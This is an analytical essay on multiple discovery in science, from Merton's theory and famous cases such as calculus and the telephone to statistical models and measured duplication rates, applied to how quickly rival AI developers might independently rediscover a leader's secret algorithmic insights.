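# Multiple discovery and how quickly rival AI developers find the same ideas

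## What is multiple discovery, and why does it matter for a lead in AI?

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. The usual examples are calculus, natural selection and the telephone (Indiana Public Media, *The phenomenon of multiple discovery*). The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject most of its vocabulary. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he shortened "independent multiple discoveries" to "multiples" and called a discovery made by only one person or team a "singleton".

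Multiple discovery bears on a practical question about AI. Suppose one developer is ahead because it has a secret method that its rivals lack, and the rivals have similar people, data and computing power. How long will they take to find the method themselves?

Merton thought that someone else would nearly always make the same discovery eventually. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an introduction to his work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", with singletons as the exceptions that need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist who left many results unpublished. Later scientists made the same discoveries without knowing of his. But the hypothesis sets no time limit. Merton counted a discovery as a multiple even if the second scientist made it years after the first, and it matters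 a great deal to a developer with a secret whether rivals find it in three months or ten years.

The secrets discussed here are algorithmic insights, meaning techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. This definition follows *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. The study excludes computing power, raw data, trained models and anything about machine learning that is already public. The insights range from tuning tricks that one researcher could explain to another over lunch to training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code.

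Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a relatively small insight. People look at pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a rival that obtained this method before its inventors published it. The rival would have had no finished model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

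Rediscovery means that a later team reaches a result through its own research, without copying it or being told about it. The rediscovery lag is the time between the first discovery and the first rediscovery, so if a developer has several rivals, the lag depends on the fastest one. Spillover is knowledge that reaches a rival in any other way, such as through papers, staff who change employers, rumour, products that outsiders can probe, or theft.

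An insight stays exclusive to one developer until rediscovery or spillover gives it to a rival. Security measures protect only against spillover. At the highest of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a developer might bar remote work, restrict travel and house its researchers on site. Even if these measures worked perfectly, the insight would stay exclusive only for the length of the rediscovery lag. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore list the chance of independent discovery among the things a developer should weigh when deciding how hard to guard an insight. They say that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others perhaps for years, but this range is a judgement, and they offer no measurements to support it.

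### Four grades of independence

Two teams can be more or less independent of each other, and the differences matter when past cases serve as evidence. Four grades cover most of the ground:

1. No contact at all. The discoverers share neither correspondence nor a scientific literature. The Maya devised a symbol for zero with no link to the peoples of Asia who devised their own.
2. Shared public background. The discoverers have read the same published work but know nothing of each other's results. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both drew on Thomas Malthus's essay on population on their way to natural selection.
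3. An existence signal. The later team knows that the thing can be done, but has no information about the method. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work.
4. Partial leakage. The later team has some of the method. Soviet physicists built their first bomb with the help of reports from Klaus Fuchs, a spy among the scientists at Los Alamos.

Cases of rediscovery are clean evidence only if the teams had no contact, or had nothing in common beyond a public background. A research team that lacks an insight has to choose a direction without knowing whether it leads anywhere, and then work out the details. Knowing that a method exists removes most of the first difficulty. A team with that knowledge will keep running experiments after a run of failures, when another team might have given up or never started. The time it takes will therefore usually understate how long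 rivals would need to find something they had no hint of. Partial leakage has the same effect, and outsiders seldom know exactly what leaked.

Since the first atomic secrets, people have disagreed about how much a rival gains from knowing the general outline of a technology. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin on an argument inside the US government in the late 1940s. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, guarded the most technical and advanced secrets and was relaxed about much of the rest. His opponents thought that merely knowing the general outline would save another country a lot of time. AI developers face the same choice when they decide how much to say about a new model.

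A developer often can't avoid revealing the outline of an idea, because the outline is visible in its product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this property observability. Outsiders may be unable to detect a subtle training trick, but the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, was plain to anyone who used one. So a developer that sells access to its best models should probably expect rivals to know that an idea works when they search for it. Cases in which rivals had that knowledge are weaker evidence of independent rediscovery, but they are a fair guide to this developer's position. A developer that keeps its best models for internal use is closer to the cases in which rivals had no such knowledge. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post for the safety research organisation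 Redwood Research, thinks that keeping models internal could become more common, because a company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release them.

In AI research, it is also hard to tell which grade a case belongs to. Shlegeris describes steady gossip, with some companies tracking rumours about their competitors well and researchers occasionally passing on what seem to be important secrets. He also reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. It is unclear from his account whether this was a multiple with two or three independent discoverers or one discovery that travelled with staff (former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic).

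It can also be hard to decide whether two discoveries are the same. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) count two papers as versions of one discovery if they build on the same earlier idea and address similar problems, a test they call functional equivalence. They identify such papers in citation data by finding those that each displaced the same earlier work. For a developer with a secret, this is a better test than an exact match, because a rival could use a different trick that saves as much computing power. Counting only exact rediscoveries would therefore make secrets look more durable than they are.

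Citation data cannot show whether the teams had been in contact, though. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix of DNA in 1953, the year James Watson and Francis Crick published their model. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished it, so this is partial leakage on the scale above.

### Why the length of the lag matters

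In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that this matters even more when many actors can build powerful systems. A project that is ahead and expects some later projects to be careless or hostile might plan to stay ahead, so that its own systems can always defend against or deter whatever the later projects build. This plan works only as long as the project keeps its lead. If the lead consists of secret insights, it lasts until rivals find those insights and train a model that uses them.

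People disagree widely about how much time safety work needs. In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner held that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin to make superintelligent AI safe, and that one to two months would leave none. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that very low risk would take many years of slower development. Lifland adds that the US lead over China is far shorter than that, and so favours an international agreement. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese developers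 seldom exceeds six months to a year.

A rediscovery lag of a year would give Aschenbrenner the low end of what he asked for, but it would be far too short for Lifland. So the lag matters most to people whose safety plans need between a few months and a few years. Anyone who needs a decade would have to be very optimistic about secrecy to count on a lag that long.

A developer can also lead for reasons other than secrets, such as having more computing power, more money or better data. A rival that works out the leader's methods gets none of these. Nor does it get the leader's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which somebody can steal and run at once. A lead in resources shrinks as fast as rivals can buy chips, build data centres, raise capital or gather data, and we can learn little about that pace from the history of multiple discovery.

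The two sorts of lead can be traded against each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold saving each year. At that pace, an exclusive insight that cuts the computing power for a given result by a factor of three is worth about a year of the whole field's algorithmic progress. A rival that never found it could still match the result by using three times as much computing power. Aschenbrenner expected American secrets, if developers protected them, to be worth 10 to 100 times the computing power, or about 2.2 to 4.4 years of progress at the same pace.

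However, more computing power may not make up for every missing insight. Aschenbrenner thought that developers would run short of training data and that scaling up the models of 2024 would then stop working, so a rival without the next breakthrough would be stuck however many chips it had. A lead built on a secret is worth much more if rivals can't progress without the secret than if it only reduces the computing power they need.

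An idea can also lose its value before any rival finds it, if a better one comes along. A rival that finds it still has to be able to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, and the same is true of a recipe the rival worked out for itself.

### What counts as a rival with similar inputs

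Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. In AI, meeting these conditions requires published knowledge, skilled people, computing power, data, and a reason to look for the idea.

Rivals used to share published knowledge more fully than any other input. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that AI researchers had published everything until a couple of years earlier, and that the leading developers had since stopped. This could lengthen the lag, because if a new insight builds on earlier ones that the leader also kept secret, even a rival with equally good staff has to find those first.

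Merton argued that a scientific genius makes alone the discoveries that many lesser scientists would otherwise have eventually made between them. A rival without the leader's best researcher may therefore still make the same discoveries, with more people and probably more time.

Computing power matters here mainly as experiment compute, which a developer uses to try out ideas rather than to train or run its final models. The Chinchilla result can be stated in one sentence, but finding it required training many models of different sizes. A university group could have guessed the result without having enough compute to test it. Data can limit a team in the same way, if an insight can only be found with data the team doesn't have.

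Of the five inputs, a reason to look is the hardest to observe from outside. Merton thought that attention came from social needs, from developments inside a science, or from both. In AI it may also come from a rival's product. An existence signal has such a strong effect because it gives a reason to look to a team that already has the other four inputs. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen, but this is a closing remark that their citation data do not test.

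Even with all five inputs in place, nobody knows how many people, of what ability, have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton pointed out that historians cannot work this out because they ordinarily know only of the scientists who made a discovery, and rarely how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If the number falls far enough, he warned, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was worried about governments that fund a single team per problem to avoid waste. His warning applies at least as well to frontier AI, where only a handful of developers can afford the largest experiments.

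## What do the famous cases of simultaneous discovery show?

Arguments that several people tend to make the same discovery independently usually rest on a few famous cases and on lists that scholars compiled by hand. Calculus, natural selection and the telephone come up most often. In all three cases, the discoverers had more in common than short accounts suggest, and their discoveries were not quite the same.

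### Calculus, natural selection and the telephone

Isaac Newton worked out his calculus in 1665 and 1666 and showed it to only a few people. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reached his own version in 1675 and published it in 1684, twenty years before Newton published a full account. Both men had learned from mathematicians who could find many particular tangents and areas but had no general method. Leibniz knew from letters sent from London that Newton had a general way of finding areas, but the letters didn't describe it. He read one of Newton's manuscripts in 1676 and received letters from Newton in 1676 and 1677, but his own dated notes from 1675 already contained the core of his method.

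*Multiple Discovery*, an encyclopedia article (Ione, 1999), reports general agreement that Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently and by different approaches. Newton thought about quantities that change over time, and Leibniz about sums and differences of infinitely small quantities. Both methods solve the same problems, so a rival who needed one could have used the other. On the scale of independence in the previous section, the case combines a shared public background with a weak existence signal.

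Testimony from the time is almost useless for deciding whether Leibniz copied Newton, so historians now rely on the dated notes. Each man accused the other of plagiarism. As president of the Royal Society, Newton appointed a committee to investigate, filled it with his supporters and wrote many of its reports. Ione notes that one report, which survives in a draft in Newton's handwriting, contains the line "no one is a proper witness in his own cause". The committee found in Newton's favor.

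Charles Darwin had the idea of natural selection by 1838 and wrote a long essay on it in 1844, but did not publish it. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same idea in early 1858, while collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, and posted his account to Darwin. Friends of Darwin presented papers by both men at the Linnean Society of London on 1 July 1858. Both men had read Malthus. The historian John Hedley Brooke points out that both also came from a Britain full of industrial competition, where an anonymous book of 1844, *Vestiges*, had already made evolution a subject of public discussion. Darwin had also told Wallace in a letter in 1857 that he was working on the origin of species, without explaining the mechanism.

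Brooke mentions John Langdon Brooks's claim that Wallace had the theory first, but seems not to believe it. The claim is hard to accept for natural selection itself, which Darwin had already described in an 1844 essay. It is more debatable whether Darwin took anything from Wallace on a narrower point, how one species splits into several. The theories also differed. Darwin built his argument on the way farmers breed animals, whereas Wallace thought domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones.

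Of the famous cases, the telephone is the one where the rivals filed closest together and where their independence is least certain. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application. Within hours, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor was still working on something and meant to patent it. Neither had yet sent intelligible speech down a wire. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages at once by using different tones, so they had the same commercial motive and similar equipment.

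Gray's caveat described a transmitter that used liquid to vary the resistance of a circuit. Bell first sent clear speech about three weeks later, with a liquid transmitter. The patent examiner at first swore that he had not shown Bell the caveat, but in 1886 he swore that he had. If the 1886 statement was true, some information leaked to Bell, but only in the last few weeks. Both men had thought of a speaking telegraph before either filed.

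Newton developed the calculus about nine years before Leibniz, and Darwin arrived at natural selection about twenty years before Wallace. Bell and Gray filed their telephone designs with the patent office within hours of each other, but a filing date is a poor guide to when someone first had an idea. Patent law also rewarded them for hurrying, while Newton and Darwin felt able to wait. Few people were working on the calculus or the origin of species, so both long lags may reflect the number of searchers more than the difficulty of the idea.

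Less famous cases can be better evidence of independent discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) describes the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. They were published in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent. In 1971, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow, on opposite sides of the Cold War, proved roughly equivalent versions of a founding theorem of computational complexity.

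### The lists and their missing denominator

A handful of cases can't show that multiples are common, so scholars collected more. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 in their paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They concluded that inventions were largely inevitable, because able people were always available and inventions appeared when existing knowledge made them possible. According to the online magazine Heleo, they believed further research could extend the list considerably. Merton and a colleague, Elinor Barber, later studied 264 cases, in work Merton reported in 1961.

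These numbers don't include the total number of discoveries. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter's point that, with so many examples, simultaneous discovery can't be very rare, but that the examples don't tell us the rate. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate, one of which found independent duplicates for only 2.9% of protein structures.

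The lists also favour important results, because historians study those. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show near-simultaneous invention in almost all of them. But important problems attract many people and, later, historians, so their duplicate solutions are both more numerous and easier to find.

One of Merton's own arguments suggests that this bias is larger. He observed that a published finding often goes unnoticed until someone else makes it again, and that findings made several times are more likely to enter the body of science. If so, multiples survive in the historical record more often than singletons, and lists drawn from that record overstate how common multiples are. But he also thought that historians and scientists treated multiples as trivial or embarrassing and avoided studying them, which would make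 the lists too short. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

It is also unclear what counts as the same discovery. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on the conservation of energy, a standard example of simultaneous discovery. Kuhn instead saw the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces from which others soon assembled the theory. The discovery of oxygen raises a similar problem. Lynch and Coulter review Kuhn's three claimants in *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences*. Carl Wilhelm Scheele published too late to affect events. Joseph Priestley thought that he had ordinary air with something removed. Antoine Lavoisier at first took the gas for air itself, and never quite described it as a modern chemist would.

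The sociologist Augustine Brannigan went further and argued that "discovery" is a label a scientific community awards afterwards. This is a serious problem for historians who count discoveries, but it matters less to an AI developer with a secret method, who cares whether a rival has something that works. Whitty suggests counting single theorems, because it is easier to tell whether two people proved the same one. That would probably give more reliable lists of multiple discoveries, but only in mathematics.

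Merton's main answer to the missing denominator was that most singletons would have been multiples if publication had not cut them short. One scientist publishes, others who were close drop the work, and history records a single discoverer. Brooke calls these "forestalled multiples". As evidence, Merton pointed to scientists' behavior, especially their anxiety about being first, which would make little sense if nobody else were close. He found the same worry in the writings of the French social thinker Saint-Simon's followers, who in 1828–29 described scientists haunted by the work of competitors. He also cited a 1958 editorial in *Science* about an information exchange meant to spare researchers from finishing a paper only to learn that someone else had already done the work.

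Forestalling surely happens, but Merton's hypothesis is very hard to test. It treats every singleton as a discovery that others would have made if they had not been forestalled, so no singleton can refute it. Whitty quotes Merton himself calling it "apparently incorrigible". Scientists' anxiety about rivals shows that they believe others are close, but they may overestimate how close.

If Merton was right, a secret insight is more likely to be rediscovered than the share of published discoveries credited to two independent discoverers would suggest, because other people keep searching until a result is published. Publication also explains why so many recorded multiples are nearly simultaneous, since others can no longer find a result independently once it is out. The short gaps in the lists are partly a result of publishing, so a developer shouldn't treat them as typical of how long a secret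 takes to be rediscovered.

### Genius, the state of knowledge, or chance

There are three rival explanations of multiples, and they lead to different expectations about secrets.

If discoveries depend on genius, multiples should be unusual, and a secret should last until a rival finds someone of comparable ability. Ione describes critics who hold something like this view and whose favourite example is Albert Einstein. They ask why one person made so many fundamental advances if the ideas were ready for anyone to find. Merton replied that great scientists take part in a great many multiples, which should not happen if they were finding things that no one else could. He counted at least 32 for Lord Kelvin.

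The second explanation is the state of knowledge at the time, or zeitgeist, in which a discovery follows once the groundwork is in place. It accounts well for cases in which one public result, which Whitty calls an "unlocking idea", leads several people to make advances at once. In 2005, three mathematicians made a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers after nearly twenty years of stalemate. In 2013, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently used it to make much larger advances. AI developers who build on the same published idea may likewise reach the next step at about the same time.

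Whitty adds that simultaneous discovery should be rarer when a result depends on a very large and difficult body of theory, because only a small group can use that theory and its members tend to coordinate. For example, Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof was very unlikely for one graph theory result, whose long 1998 proof used methods that few people had mastered. Frontier AI also has few people with the right tools, but rival companies don't coordinate, so the comparison is only partial.

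Accidents fit the zeitgeist account less well. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after an image of his bones appeared on a photographic plate. Ione recounts that William Crookes, who invented the type of tube involved, had already seen photographic plates fog near one and had sent the tubes back to the manufacturer as defective. Two men in Pennsylvania had made similar pictures six years before Röntgen and filed them away. The knowledge and equipment were widespread, but most people who saw the effect ignored it. Lemley says that true singletons in technology often come from an accident or experimental error. Rival AI developers may therefore take longer to find an insight that one of them stumbled on than one that everybody is looking for.

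The third explanation is chance. Many people search, each has a small probability of finding any given result, and some results happen to get two finders while others get none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, summarises a 1979 study that compared the three explanations using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. The study examined how many discoverers each multiple had, and whether eminent scientists took part in more multiples or tended to come first. Chance did best and zeitgeist came second. Simonton treated the explanations as parts of a single probabilistic one, which seems right, since the state of knowledge can determine how likely a discovery is and luck can decide who makes it.

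### The Poisson model

The chance account also offers a way around the missing denominator. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, representing researchers, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, representing findable results. Each man has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching for a particular apple, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one man reaches for it is also about 37%, which leaves about 26% for two or more.

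The general form is the Poisson distribution. If results have λ discoverers on average, the probability that a given result has exactly k of them is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With λ = 1, this gives the same 37%, 37% and 26%.

Even if discovery were pure luck, over a quarter of findable results would be multiples, so a long list of multiples doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. If the zeitgeist made discoveries nearly certain, λ would have to be much larger. For fewer than 5% of results to go unfound, λ would have to be about 3, and then four in five results would be multiples.

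When λ is 1, about 42% of the results that anyone finds are multiples (26 out of 63). The chance that a given discoverer shares a result with someone else is higher, because popular results have more discoverers. In a large field, the number of other people who find the same result also follows the Poisson curve, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), or 63%. This chance covers the whole period of searching, and the model does not specify how long that is.

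Merton's list and the Ogburn and Thomas list both record how many discoverers each case had, so the shape of the Poisson curve can be checked against them. The table shows the Poisson prediction for λ = 1, scaled to the length of each list.

| Discoverers | Poisson, 264 cases | Merton | Poisson, 148 cases | Ogburn and Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 | 103 | 90 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 | 34 | 36 |
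| 4 | 15 | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 | 0.3 | 6 |

The Poisson curve fits well for results with two, three or four discoverers, which make up more than 90% of the cases in both lists. Simonton concluded in 1978 that the curve could predict almost all of the variation in them. It fails for results with many discoverers, since Merton had 11 cases with six or more and the curve predicts fewer than one.

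The same failure shows up in the estimate of λ. Under a Poisson curve, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets should equal λ/3, quadruplets divided by triplets should equal λ/4, and so on, so every pair of neighbouring rows should imply the same λ. In Merton's list, the implied λ rises from about 0.9 for doublets and triplets to 1.3 for triplets and quadruplets and 1.8 for quadruplets and quintuplets, so one average rate does not describe all of these discoveries.

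### Is the tail too long for chance?

Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a different curve in 1983 to account for communication. They thought that news of a discovery lowers the chance that anyone else will make it, an effect statisticians call negative contagion. This would make discoveries with many discoverers rarer.

Simonton replied in 1986 that the contagion in three separate lists was so small that the new curve and the old one gave almost the same predictions. The contagion was also positive, meaning that a result with one discoverer was slightly more likely than average to have another. The communication theory predicts the opposite. The same counts could also arise without discoveries spreading, if some results are easier to find than others or have more people looking for them.

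Li and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion in 2025. They found a long tail, meaning many more results with a large number of discoverers than a Poisson curve allows, in four datasets:

- Merton's 264 cases, from 1600 to 1950
- 1,434 multiples that Simonton collected over a decade, from 1350 to 1990
- 880 multiples in the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, from 1999 to 2017
- 624 groups of breakthrough papers that they identified themselves from citations, from 1900 to 2020

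Simonton and Li's team disagree less than they appear to. Most multiples have two or three discoverers, and a Poisson curve fits those well. Cases with six or nine discoverers are rare but still more frequent than the curve predicts, so a test that concentrates on the tail will reject it.

Some of the tail in the older lists may come from how people compiled them, since a historian is more likely to miss a discovery with two obscure claimants than one with nine. Simonton suspected in 1978 that the lists greatly undercount multiples with few discoverers. The protein data should have less of this bias, because laboratories deposit nearly every structure they solve. But researchers counted two structures as a match if the proteins were more than 50% similar, so some of these multiples involve related proteins rather than the same one.

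### Does displacing the same paper make two discoveries the same?

The fourth dataset is the newest kind of evidence, and it depends on a citation measure. To calculate it, Li and colleagues take a paper and sort later papers into three groups. N_i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references. N_j is the number that cite both. N_k is the number that cite the references but not the paper. The disruption index is then

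D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

Suppose 90 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 50 cite only the references. D is (90 − 10)/150, or about 0.53. A high D means later researchers cite the new paper in place of the work it built on. Li and colleagues show that D depends heavily on the paper's most-cited reference, which on average collects about 40% of all citations to a paper's references. They therefore read a high D as a sign that the paper has displaced that earlier work, as light bulbs displaced candles.

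They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and treated those that shared a most-cited reference as versions of one discovery. The method works well for Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who in 1936 independently showed that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in formal logic. Church used a system of symbolic functions and Turing an imaginary machine, but both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper.

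But two papers can displace the same famous paper without making the same discovery, because each may solve a different problem that it raised. Li and colleagues defend the measure by showing that highly disruptive papers share a field label with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. The labels are as broad as "Molecular Biology", though, and almost any paper shares a field with the work it cites most. A better comparison would have been with ordinary papers and their most-cited references.

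The transformer, the design behind today's language models, shows another limit of this method. Among the references in the 2017 paper that introduced it, the most widely cited is a 1997 paper on long short-term memory, an earlier design for processing sequences. Transformers have largely replaced that design in language models, but people kept citing the older work, so the 2017 paper's D is only 0.03, far below the 0.2 threshold. If several teams had invented the transformer separately and published their work, this method could have missed all of them.

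The measure also doesn't test for independence. A paper from 1990 can be grouped with one from 1970 that its authors had read closely, and Li and colleagues write in a figure caption that multiples "are not independent". The long tail in this dataset could also come from citation habits. A few papers collect a very large share of citations, so they will be the most-cited reference of many later papers even if those papers have little else in common. This dataset is the weakest of the four as evidence of rediscovery.

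Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results support Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable. The shape of the tail can't establish that, because all four datasets record results with two or more discoverers, and inevitability is a claim about results with one or none. In another 1986 paper, Simonton ran six computer simulations of discovery, which differed in whether researchers heard of one another's successes and failures and in whether some results were easier than others. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of results that nobody found. The 37% in Price's orchard therefore rests on an assumption about the curve that the lists can't confirm.

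A long tail suggests that some results are much easier to find than others, which affects the odds that someone else will find a developer's secret. Suppose that a quarter of findable results would have three discoverers on average and the rest only a third of one, so that the overall average is still 1. Then 55% of results are never found, 22% are found once and 23% are found more than once. The share found more than once is close to the Poisson figure. But if a developer held one of the easy results, there would be a 95% chance that someone else would find it too, compared with only 28% for a hard one. The average rate would be a poor guide in either case, and the developer couldn't be sure which kind of result it had.

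## How often are discoveries made twice when all discoveries are counted?

To measure how often people make the same discovery twice, a researcher has to start from a full population, such as every project in a field or every patent a country grants, and count the ones that have a duplicate. Several teams have tried this since the 1960s, and their estimates range from about 0.02% to about 8%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how similar two results had to be to count as the same and how long the researchers kept looking for a duplicate.

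### Asking scientists

The earliest attempt to find out was a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom in spring 1966. He asked American scientists whether anyone had ever "anticipated" them, or scooped them in today's terms, by publishing a discovery first. In *Competition in Science* (1974), he reported that more than 60% said this had happened to them at least once, and about a third worried that it would happen to their current work.

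Clancy reports that Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project and the risk was constant throughout, the chance of losing any one project to a rival was about 2.5%.

At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need to do about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one, which is the career figure Clancy reports. The typical respondent seems unlikely to have done that many, so 2.5% is probably somewhat low. One reason may be that scientists often drop a project after learning that a rival has beaten them, so it is no longer their current work. The survey also relied on scientists' memories and on their own judgement of whether the rival's result was the same.

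### Protein structures

The best census so far covers the shapes of proteins. Structural biologists usually find a protein's shape by crystallizing it and firing X-rays at the crystals. Journals require them to deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the bank keeps it secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the bank releases the structure after a year. The bank therefore includes completed projects that were never published, and its dates show whether one team could have seen another's result.

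Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find races. They counted a team as scooped if a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public between the deposit and release of the team's own structure. In one race, a group at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a group at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden did, and the bank released it two months before Leiden's. Leiden's paper was under review by then, and the group wrote that Irvine had found the two proteins in essentially the same position relative to each other.

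Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of projects lost a race like this one. Just under 5% took part in one, as winner or loser.

Both figures probably understate how often teams duplicated each other. They cover only the few months between deposit and release, so they leave out every team that lost while it was still analysing its data. In a separate analysis of projects with usable dates, Hill and Stein counted 1,778 teams that lost to a rival after collecting their X-ray data but before depositing a structure, compared with 979 that lost after depositing. If the same ratio holds across the archive, around 8% of teams lost at some point after collecting their data. The earlier losses are weaker evidence of independent rediscovery, because those teams could use the rival's published structure to finish their own, and Hill and Stein found signs that they did. Teams that gave up when the rival's structure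 appeared, and never deposited one, are not counted at all.

The choice of denominator lowers the figure too. The archive has 30,153 groups of similar proteins, with about six deposits in each, so many of the 67,297 projects in the sample must be follow-up work on proteins that someone had already solved. Those projects had no chance of being first. Dividing the 1,611 races by the number of groups gives a little over 5%. Hill and Stein also dropped races in which the competitors finished within two weeks of each other, since they wanted a clear winner, but near ties count as duplicates too.

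Structural biology isn't a typical field. Everyone can see which proteins are unsolved, 91% of structures come from the same technique, and there is one right answer. This makes it unusually easy for two teams to pick the same target, and for an outsider to see that they did. The field is also secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said that they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. That secrecy makes the field more like competition between AI companies than most academic fields are, though two protein structures are much easier to compare than two ways of training a model.

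The same survey weakens Merton's argument that scientists' anxiety about being first shows that rivals are close behind. Hill and Stein asked the biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance of being scooped before publication. The average answer was 27%. The real figure was 2.9% for all projects and 8.1% for a subsample chosen to match the question, in which one of the racing teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. The biologists therefore overestimated the risk at least threefold, so their anxiety is poor evidence of how often someone else is close to the same discovery.

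### Shared words and shared citations

Researchers have also looked for duplicates in the text of papers. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) studied 6,456 papers by people active in that field, which applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They listed the technical terms used in those papers between 1991 and 2006, then looked for new terms that appeared between 2007 and 2011. Clancy reports that 3,488 new terms appeared again in at least one later year, and that 197 of these (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had authors in common, so Clancy guesses that the share of terms introduced independently is nearer 2% or 3%.

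Painter and colleagues then examined five terms that appeared in every later year: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. Twenty-two papers introduced these terms, and the researchers judged 19 of the papers to be independent, mainly because they shared no authors.

But these terms were new only to that collection of papers, and scientists elsewhere had used them for years. Papers that introduced the same term also often reported quite different findings. Of the five that introduced "triglyceride" in 2009, one was about lung development in rats and another was about diet and metabolic illness among adults in Samoa. So the 5.6% measures how often several researchers bring the same concept into a field in the same year, which involves much less overlap than finding the same result. It is very weak evidence of how soon a rival would find a particular secret.

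When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to cite both papers inside the same brackets. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, used this habit to search automatically for pairs of papers. The search, described in *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020), found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard explains that each pair comes with four measures of similarity, including how close together the papers appeared and whether a journal printed them back to back. Users can decide how similar two papers must be to count as twins.

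PubMed held 29.3 million papers, so the pairs cover at most about 0.07% of them. However, the search could find a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and at least three papers citing both were available in full text. Clancy points out that nobody knows how many papers meet these conditions. If only one PubMed paper in 40 did, the pairs would make up about 3% of the eligible papers, in line with the protein figure. The count also depends heavily on the version of the search. An earlier version, used in Bikard's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013), found 578 simultaneous discoveries.

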